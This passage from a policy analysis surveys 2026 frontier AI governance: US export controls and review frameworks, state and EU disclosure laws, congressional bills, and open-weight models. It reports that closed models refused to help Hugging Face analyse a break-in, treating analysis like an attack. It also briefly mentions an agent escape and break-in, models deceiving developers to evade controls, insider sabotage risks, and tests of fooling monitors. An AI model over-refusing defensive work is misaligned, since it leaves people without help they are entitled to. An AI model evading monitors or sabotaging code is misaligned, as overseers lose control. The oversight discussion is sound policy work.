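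Using a model over the internet may not even count as an export. If a company releases controlled technology or its source code to a foreign citizen in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. But someone who types a question into Fable gets text back and never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. BIS wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

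The department could argue that access to a model amounts to release because a foreign laboratory can distill it, training a copy on its answers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs, yet the rules expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with a model one.

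Rozenshtein considers the government's position plausible but unsettled, and shows that it depends on exactly what the department was controlling. The weights are the clearest case of a technology, but they never leave Anthropic's computers, so a control on them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem. Particular answers might also qualify if they contain information needed to develop a controlled cyber weapon, but that would not obviously justify cutting off every foreign user, including those who want help with ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets. In January, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreign remote use, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover access in general.

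Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. Anthropic chose to negotiate. The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which left the question unsettled.

Legion also raised a free-speech argument. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, the blocking of speech before anyone has heard it. Whether this protects AI models depends on which part of the technology a court considers. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get a government licence before publishing Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. A district court accepted that his source code was speech, because programmers use it to communicate ideas. The appeals court did not extend this to object code, which gives instructions only to a machine. The case never reached the Supreme Court and is not binding precedent.

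Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that weights resemble object code, since nobody reads billions of numbers to learn what another person thinks. The First Amendment therefore probably protects training algorithms but not weights. It probably also protects text that people produce with a model, as their own speech. This poses a problem for an order like the one in June, which stopped people from producing any text with Fable but left the weights in place.

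Mark and Scher also distinguish publication bans from licensing. If the government classified AI research and banned its publication, it would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety, and few bans survive that test. Courts more readily accept a licensing system with fair procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide within a short fixed period and to defend any ban in court, where a judge must rule promptly. The letter to Anthropic took effect within hours and gave no specific reasons, so it would probably fail if a court applied this standard to AI models. A review with deadlines and appeals might meet the standard, but Mark and Scher argue that Congress would have to create it.

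### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

While Fable was still unavailable, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. Axios' source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

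OpenAI complied and began a limited preview on 26 June, but said publicly that such a process should not become the "long-term default" (quoted in RANE, 2026). The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. The delay lasted 12 days, and no customer lost a model they had already built into their work. This was a much better way to buy time than the June letter. But OpenAI still had no published standard to meet, and it knew what had just happened to Anthropic.

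On 4 August, at the White House, officials presented OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies with the voluntary framework required by the June order. The companies agreed to it, and the administration decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together its contents from press reports and a person familiar with the briefing. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, without clearly defining either condition. Companies submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days, and a mixed group of officials reviews it in a high-security environment that logs all access.

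The developer's own employees would also have limited access to the model during the review. This limit could matter more than the delay to customers, because few legal obligations apply to a company's internal use of its models. It would also burden a company that relies on its newest model to write code.

The framework treats open models very differently. It explicitly does not restrict them after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. One reason is that a voluntary review could never have covered Chinese developers, who don't need the US government's goodwill. Washington might instead use procurement or access rules to deal with their models.

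The exemption is hard to reconcile with the argument for seeing models first. Seeing a model before release is more valuable when the model is open, because nobody can recall published weights. On the reported terms, Meta's closed Muse Wonder could fall under the framework, while Muse Spark Open could not. The exemption does little harm as long as open models are well behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, but it would do much more if they caught up.

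Twenty-eight organisations asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. The signatories of their letter, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), range from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Center for American Progress. They accepted that officials might have good reasons to withhold some parts, but wanted to know the standards, the structure and how the process works. They also pointed out that Congress could hardly write a law on the subject without seeing the rules already in use. As of early November the administration was still refusing to publish the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

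### The White House Accord and its task force

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say 'Super Intelligence'...* (November 2026).

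Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to be led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force adopted its charter in mid-October and told the laboratories to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

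On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. By 31 December each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards follow in January. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the Accord carries no penalties for missing these dates.

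Under the June order, officials look for dangerous cyber capabilities in a model shortly before its release. The Accord relies instead on auditors, who could look at how a company works all year round, including its use of models that it never releases. But each company chooses, and presumably pays, its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

### Objections and the administration's replies

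The most common objection is that the United States now has a licensing system that the government denies having. Dean Ball, the main staff author of the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, called it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). Ball complained that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval.

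Officials reply that the process is voluntary and that the June order expressly rules out licensing. Sacks added that the review was for models with a real jump in cyber capabilities, not for every new version. But when a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward, he said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company that takes part because it fears an export order isn't really volunteering. Kessler also rejected a suggestion that BIS write more rules, saying he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

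The critics disagree about what should replace the present system. R Street, a free-market think tank, argues that the government should not have the power to shut down a model whenever someone finds a flaw, because all software has flaws that need patching. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June order the worst version of licensing, because officials acted arbitrarily and only after release. That criticism is compatible with a proper licensing law. Anthropic itself wants a statutory process for blocking unsafe models, and several bills in Congress would create one.

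Others worry that a president could use the power against political opponents. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while refusing the Democratic National Committee, or hold back a company's model to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Nobody has shown that either has happened.

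Critics do have a real example in Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon when the export order came. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld that label in September, although another court had found a parallel one to be unconstitutional retaliation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order.

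Allies of the administration deny that the dispute played a part. The treatment of GPT-5.6 supports them to some extent, since officials also restricted OpenAI, with which they had a better relationship. But they were gentler with OpenAI, which got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got 90 minutes. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball says he thinks officials were genuinely worried about security and knew too little about frontier AI, but that politics also influenced the decision. He adds that the official explanation kept changing, and ended with a complaint that Anthropic had given SK Telecom, a South Korean company, access.

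Large firms may gain from the arrangement even when it restricts them. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the leading developers can help write the rules and then benefit from official status as trusted partners. It cites the law firm A&O Shearman, which advises companies to approach agencies early to position themselves for that status because the order sets no criteria for it. Smaller laboratories told Nolan that customers might come to prefer "government-approved" closed models.

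The administration can answer that it left open models alone, which mostly helps the challengers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition. The June order also provides for helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. Whether this offsets the large firms' advantage depends mostly on who the trusted partners are, and the government hasn't published the list.

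Delay also costs laboratories money. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that a laboratory earns back the cost of a model in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of waiting reduces its income. How much it loses depends on who else has to wait. If all the American laboratories submit their best closed models to the government and wait a month, none falls behind the others, but developers of open models, including Chinese ones, can use the time to catch up.

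Ball worries most about what he calls "government monopolization of frontier AI", which he says would threaten civil liberties under any president. Intelligence officials could end up testing models the public doesn't know exist against secret standards. The NSA's influence may already extend beyond testing, since The New York Times reported in early December that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Ball was about to join OpenAI when he gave this warning, so he had an interest in the matter, but his reasoning doesn't depend on that. He thinks a society learns to handle a new technology because many people try it and notice different things, and that a small circle of officials will miss a lot. In Fable's case, the technique that so alarmed the government came from researchers at Amazon.

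## The case for a legal duty to inform the public

Dean Ball's worry about a small group of officials applies equally to a small group of company staff, who also have reasons to withhold bad news. Advocates of a public disclosure duty want anyone with relevant knowledge to be able to check developers' claims about their models.

People who bear a risk have a claim to know about it, especially if they never agreed to it. Someone who distrusts a chatbot can avoid using it, but can't avoid a power cut that somebody else causes with it. A warning label does little for that person. They can still vote, sue or press for precautions, but only if they know about the risk. This argument supports publishing how a model could harm people and how its developer guards against that, but not how the model was trained, which bystanders don't need to know.

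Publication also lets outside experts catch mistakes. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic invited David Rein of METR to attack some of its internal systems for monitoring agents, and that over three weeks he found several new vulnerabilities. Evaluators normally have to negotiate what they may reveal, and *Total research transparency would be nice* criticizes the requirement that they justify in advance every piece of information they want to share. Other developers could learn from disclosures too, which is one reason Kolt and Brass, in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, want companies to report safety-critical information to industry and civil society as well as to government.

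A legal duty to inform the public would also help outsiders judge the overseers. If officials and a company agree in private that a model is safe, nobody else can tell whether the officials reviewed it carefully, carelessly or as a favour to the company. The Trump administration's unpublished testing framework has this problem. With a public record, a journalist or a member of Congress can at least compare what a company said with what happened later.

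### The Kokotajlo–Ball proposal

Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disagreed about SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024 after months of debate. They still disagreed about it after the veto, but a few weeks later they published a joint plan, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024).

They agreed that nobody knew how far AI would go in the next decade. It might matter about as much as word processing, or it might produce something smarter than humans. A duty to disclose is attractive under this much uncertainty because the information is useful whichever forecast is right. They also pointed out that the frontier companies all say AI policy should come from democratic deliberation, which is impossible if the public doesn't know what the companies are building. Voters might then support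 "clueless laws", or do nothing when they should act. At worst, only a company and a few senior officials would know about a system that could change the world.

The plan has four parts:

- A company would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, as its own safety plan defines one, without explaining how it got there. A government institute could make the announcement without naming the company.
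- Companies would publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, so that users could tell intended behaviour from faults.
- Companies would publish their safety cases, which are written arguments that a model will not cause a catastrophe. They could redact sensitive parts, and no regulator would have to approve the documents.
- The law would protect employees who report violations or extreme risks.

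Anthropic later made a similar case in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, arguing that published safety frameworks would give policymakers the evidence to decide whether they need stricter rules. Its proposed minimum rules would also require a company to confirm, before each frontier release, that it had implemented its framework. Anthropic already published much of this material, so such a law would have been less of a burden for it than for more secretive rivals.

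California and New York have since adopted versions of some of these ideas. The first part of the plan has made the least progress, since neither state requires companies to tell the public about a capability when they first observe it.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned an expert report, and SB 53 follows many of its recommendations. He signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the new law leaves out several of SB 1047's requirements, including safety procedures before training, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees the same move from liability towards transparency in bills from New York and Michigan.

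The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including compute used for later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. With each new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

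SB 53 also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. This matters because the economic argument that companies will reveal nearly everything without a law requiring it assumes that they can't lie.

The rules on incidents are weaker than their short deadlines suggest. Under the statute's definition, a theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if it happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore argue that an escape like the one that reached Hugging Face did not qualify, if nobody was hurt and the agent deceived no one. The public also doesn't see the reports, which go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office will publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

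SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the authorities or to their managers, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But this protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage safety risks. An engineer who finds a problem while doing other work has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

New York's legislature passed a different bill, the RAISE Act, which originally covered models trained with over $100 million of computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The final version, signed on 27 March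 2026, takes most of its definitions from California's law, including the $500 million revenue threshold.

New York's law still differs from California's in important ways. Pozza, Scott and White point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that developers must report incidents to New York within 72 hours. A company that operates in both states will have to investigate quickly enough to meet that deadline, so the 15 days California allows won't help it much. New York also lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services write rules, so officials can specify what a framework must contain without going back to the legislature. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, and employees must therefore rely on the state's general labour law.

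### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union sets a lower threshold. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so C was about 3.8 × 10^25. That is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. DeepSeek's V3, the basis of R1, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below both thresholds, despite R1's strong performance.

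European officials can deal with such cases because the Commission may also designate a model on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of users. A developer can also argue that a model above the threshold is not dangerous. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose avoiding the problem by regulating large developers instead of particular models. California's revenue test partly follows this approach, but it probably exempts a company like Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model and presumably earns very little.

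Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that they will reach it. Officials can therefore hear of a model before training ends, much earlier than anyone in California would. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with these duties. Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each new model that covers its risk assessment and safeguards. The Code also requires them to report any theft of model weights within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt.

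The public gets much less information than the regulator. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Europeans therefore have little information with which to judge whether the regulator is doing its job.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

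Open-source models get a narrow exemption. Their developers need not prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they must still publish the training summary and have a copyright policy. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. It also requires a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model, so an open-weight model with commercial restrictions, such as Muse Spark Open, would probably not qualify.

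The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand documents, examine models, order companies to restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union |
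|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Training compute | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^25 FLOP (presumption) |
| Revenue threshold for main duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
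| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Federal attempts to displace state laws

The Trump administration wants a single national standard for AI. On 11 December 2025, after Republicans in Congress had failed to pass a moratorium on state AI laws, Trump signed an executive order against those laws. *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasons for the order, including that a patchwork of state rules would slow the United States in its race with China.

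An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so this one works indirectly. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026, and threatened states with such laws with the loss of some federal broadband money. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, which might override state ones. So even the administration's campaign against state laws left room for a federal disclosure duty. New York went ahead despite the order, and Hochul signed the final RAISE Act 16 days after the Commerce Department's list was due.

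Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, is much more secure if Congress enacts it. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because its preemption was so broad.

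Choosing between federal and state law can mean gaining some reporting requirements and losing others. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's definition of a reportable incident would have required developers to report some incidents that harmed nobody and that the state laws do not cover. But the definition left out models that deceive their developers, which the state laws include.

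In July the sponsors turned part of the draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption. It would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, while mostly leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were still working in September on a draft that would override state laws. Two days after that article, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked senators not to give up strong state laws for weaker federal ones. In its letter, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition called for federal law to be a minimum that states could add to.

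The coalition's position has gained ground. None of the three main bills before Congress in early December would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift. State laws also vary less than their opponents feared, at least for frontier models, because New York rewrote its law to match California's.

### Disclosure or approval: the three bills in Congress

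All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in what happens if the regulator does nothing.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on disclosure. The July version required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. The revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards. A company that has met its duties can release a model unless the government steps in.

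The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so a delay by the regulator would delay the release. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The act would at least give companies a written law to refer to, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not have in June.

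The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, combines disclosure with government-set standards. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties among the bill's provisions. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before staff or customers used them, whereas the other two bills rely on independent organisations. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties.

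The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. Its emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would take effect after 18 months. By then, developers would probably have released and replaced several generations of models.

### Reporting on models that never leave the company

A duty that starts when a company releases a model does not cover models that only its own staff use. California partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The European Code requires developers to describe in a model report how they use the model, including to build or test other models. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither rule specifies exactly what companies should disclose about internal use, and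 they propose a list.

Their list covers any model that does "privileged tasks" such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's infrastructure, even if the public can use the same model. This makes sense because the danger depends partly on what the model has access to. A coding agent used by a customer can damage that customer's software, but the same agent inside the laboratory could insert a vulnerability into the code that trains its successor, or poison the training data.

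Companies would answer questions about each model's capabilities, its uses, the safeguards around it and who is responsible for it. One question is how long the model typically works without human direction, which could be seconds or days. Outsiders could use the answer to estimate roughly how much damage a faulty model could do before anyone noticed. Another is whether the company has tried to get the model to fool its monitors. A company learns much more about its safeguards from such tests than from only watching for misbehaviour in normal use.

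Charnock and colleagues also want scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test research engineering and software work, so that outsiders can spot a sudden jump. They admit that these tests are hard to run reliably and that the best models may soon score too high for the results to mean much.

A detailed account of a monitoring system could help a thief, or a misaligned model trying to avoid detection, so it would go only to auditors and regulators. A company could tell regulators immediately which public model an internal model is related to, and publish that information after a short delay.

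Members of Congress have also taken up the issue. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can develop their successors on their own. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The SAFE AI Act would go well beyond reporting by letting CAISI make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep a specified level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

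### Objections and replies

Some companies object to the cost. Testing models and writing reports takes skilled staff, and a company that serves California, New York and Europe has to meet the different forms and deadlines of three authorities. The revenue thresholds exempt small American developers from most of this work, and the largest companies already publish many of the same results when they release a model. New York has also reduced the duplication a little by allowing its new office to accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reports.

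The worry about trade secrets is more serious, because competitors can read a published report too. SB 53 lets developers redact their documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years, so investigators can later check whether the stated reasons were true. In the meantime, the company decides what counts as a secret, and readers can't tell whether a redacted paragraph contains a training technique or an embarrassing test result.

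Kokotajlo and Ball would have companies reveal that a model has a capability but not how they produced it. This protects the method, but a laboratory unsure whether a line of research will work would still save time and money by learning that a competitor had succeeded. Leaving out the company's name adds little protection when so few companies could have produced the capability.

Disclosure laws may also conflict with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. American courts usually allow rules that require plain factual statements about a product. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation, because the reports forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. A company could make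 the same argument against having to publish its views on catastrophic risk, but the argument would be much weaker against having to publish test results and incident reports.

Critics who want stricter rules say disclosure produces paperwork without making AI safer. SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its published framework but lets it decide how much to promise, so the company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September concluded that transparency "will continue to fall short" unless the government also sets binding standards.

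Defenders of disclosure have a partial answer. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to work better when they expect an audit. They hope that companies will compete to look responsible once people can compare them. Published frameworks also show legislators which precautions are already normal in the industry and so would be easy to require of everyone.

But these pressures depend on someone being able to penalise a careless company. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, California's maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, or 0.01 per cent of revenue, while the European maximum is $300 million, or 3 per cent. A company behind its competitors could easily decide that the Californian fine was worth paying.

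## The case for publishing model weights

A company that has to publish a safety report still chooses most of the tests and writes up the results itself. Supporters of open weights would rather give outsiders the model, so that anyone with the skills and computers can check what it does. They also expect open models to cut prices, weaken the largest companies and free users from dependence on a supplier.

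### The industry letter of July 2026

Many companies made this case in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter posted by Microsoft. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort. The Chinese business site Huxiu, in *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (2026), counts 25 signatories on 24 July and 133 four days later, and the list later grew to about 270. The signatories include Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, SpaceX and Palantir, along with companies with an obvious stake in open models, such as Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral.

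Google and OpenAI joined the letter over the first weekend. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that both still depend on selling access to closed models, and that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to decline. Meta has since withheld the weights of its best model, Muse Wonder. This broke no promise, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing anything. Its signatories ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, datasets and testing tools.

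OpenAI's signature on the letter is weak evidence of enthusiasm for open models. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the company as opposing them.

### What users gain

The letter compares open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and which anyone can inspect for faults. The comparison is a little generous, because nobody can find a fault by reading 816 billion numbers the way a programmer can by reading source code. But researchers with the weights can watch the model's internal calculations while it answers, retrain it to see whether a hidden behaviour appears, and repeat a test years later on exactly the same version. A company that provides access through an API can prevent all three.

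Open models can also help people whom closed models refuse. When an agent powered by OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff first asked Claude Opus and Fable to help analyse the attack. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts that the models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an exploit like launching one. Hugging Face then made progress with Nvidia's compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu). OpenAI has a programme for verified defenders that is meant to prevent such refusals, but using it would have required Hugging Face to send evidence of the break-in to OpenAI, whose models had powered the agent.

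Keeping data in the country also matters to ordinary businesses. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Two congressional committees oppose such use but accepted that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending customers' data directly to China.

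A supplier cannot switch off a downloaded model. Anthropic's customers lost Fable within hours in June, whereas a company with its own copy of GLM-5.2 could have kept using it whatever Z.ai or either government did. Brookings adds that running a model locally in a rescue drone or an electric car avoids the delay of sending data to a distant computer and the risk of losing the connection. But owning a model's current weights does not give a company the right to later versions. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take six months, although it could drop most of its other Chinese models almost immediately.

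More customers probably choose open models for their lower cost than for any of these other reasons. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) says Chinese models can cost up to 50 times less than American ones. American Action Forum cites a figure that is probably a better guide to an ordinary customer's bill, which is that closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average.

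Supporters also make a political argument about concentrated power. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg wrote on 28 July that widely available "personal superintelligence" would protect people from a future run by a few companies and governments. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* applies similar reasoning to countries. Most governments, universities and start-ups will never train a frontier model, so they will adapt someone else's to their own languages and laws. The country that supplies the model will gain revenue and influence over technical standards. The article argues that if the United States restricts its own open models, these institutions will use Chinese ones.

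The developer's influence is harder to trace than the revenue. Someone who has downloaded a model can change it without asking the developer, so any influence has to come through the tools people build around the model, the habits they form and their wish for the next version.

### How widely people use open models

Just Security reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, a larger share than American models. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because an automated system may fetch a fresh copy each time it starts, while Airbnb could download Qwen once and serve millions of people with it. Downloads also don't translate directly into products or revenue, according to the same article.

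It also counts more than 200,000 derivative models built from Qwen. A derivative is a version that someone has retrained, compressed or merged with another model. Making one takes more effort than downloading a model, so this count is better evidence that developers are building on Qwen, but it doesn't measure how many of these versions anyone uses.

Another measure is each country's share of the tokens that models process. Huxiu puts Chinese models' share of American use at a peak of 46 per cent in the summer of 2026. Any such share depends heavily on whose traffic is counted. A routing service, which passes customers' requests to many competing models, can record which one answers. But its customers shop around, so they probably choose cheap models more often than a bank with a yearly contract would. It also can't count the use of models that companies run on their own servers.

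Congress got a better measure of actual use by asking companies directly. DoorDash told investigators that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operation. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid the Chinese developers anything, so a survey of the developers' sales would have missed both companies.

Some customers don't know they are using a Chinese model. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding product, on a model from Moonshot AI, and the public learned of this only when an independent developer identified the underlying model.

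### How a company profits from a free model

A developer that spends a fortune on a model and lets people download it for free can still earn money from it, because few users want to run the model themselves. The developer can host it and charge for each request, adapt it for a particular customer, or sell agents that use it. But other cloud companies can host the same weights without having paid for the training, which keeps the developer's margin thin.

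A developer can recover some of that money with a licence that gives small users the model for free but requires large ones, including hosting companies, to negotiate a fee or a share of revenue. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a report with the House select committee on China, finds that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to make separate agreements. The developer then has to find out who is using the model, which can be hard, as Composer 2 shows.

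Nvidia profits in a different way. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) explains that the company gains from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. For example, a business might spend $100 a month on a closed model, with $40 paying for computing and $60 going to the developer. If an open model did the same work for $40, the business could get two and a half times as much work for its $100, and all of the money would pay for computing. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026) reports that Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models.

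The calculation changes if the business saves the $60. Ma (2026) notes that cheaper open models could reduce demand for chips, and laboratories that lose revenue to these models would have less to spend on training. Huang is evidently betting that lower prices will increase use enough to more than make up for this.

A free model can also hurt a competitor. Meta has advertising income, so it can afford to give away the kind of model that OpenAI and Anthropic need to sell. According to the House committees, Chinese developers can undercut American prices partly because state funds and subsidised computing help cover their heavy losses. Their low prices therefore don't show that giving models away is a sustainable business.

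### Why the 2025 export rule exempted published weights

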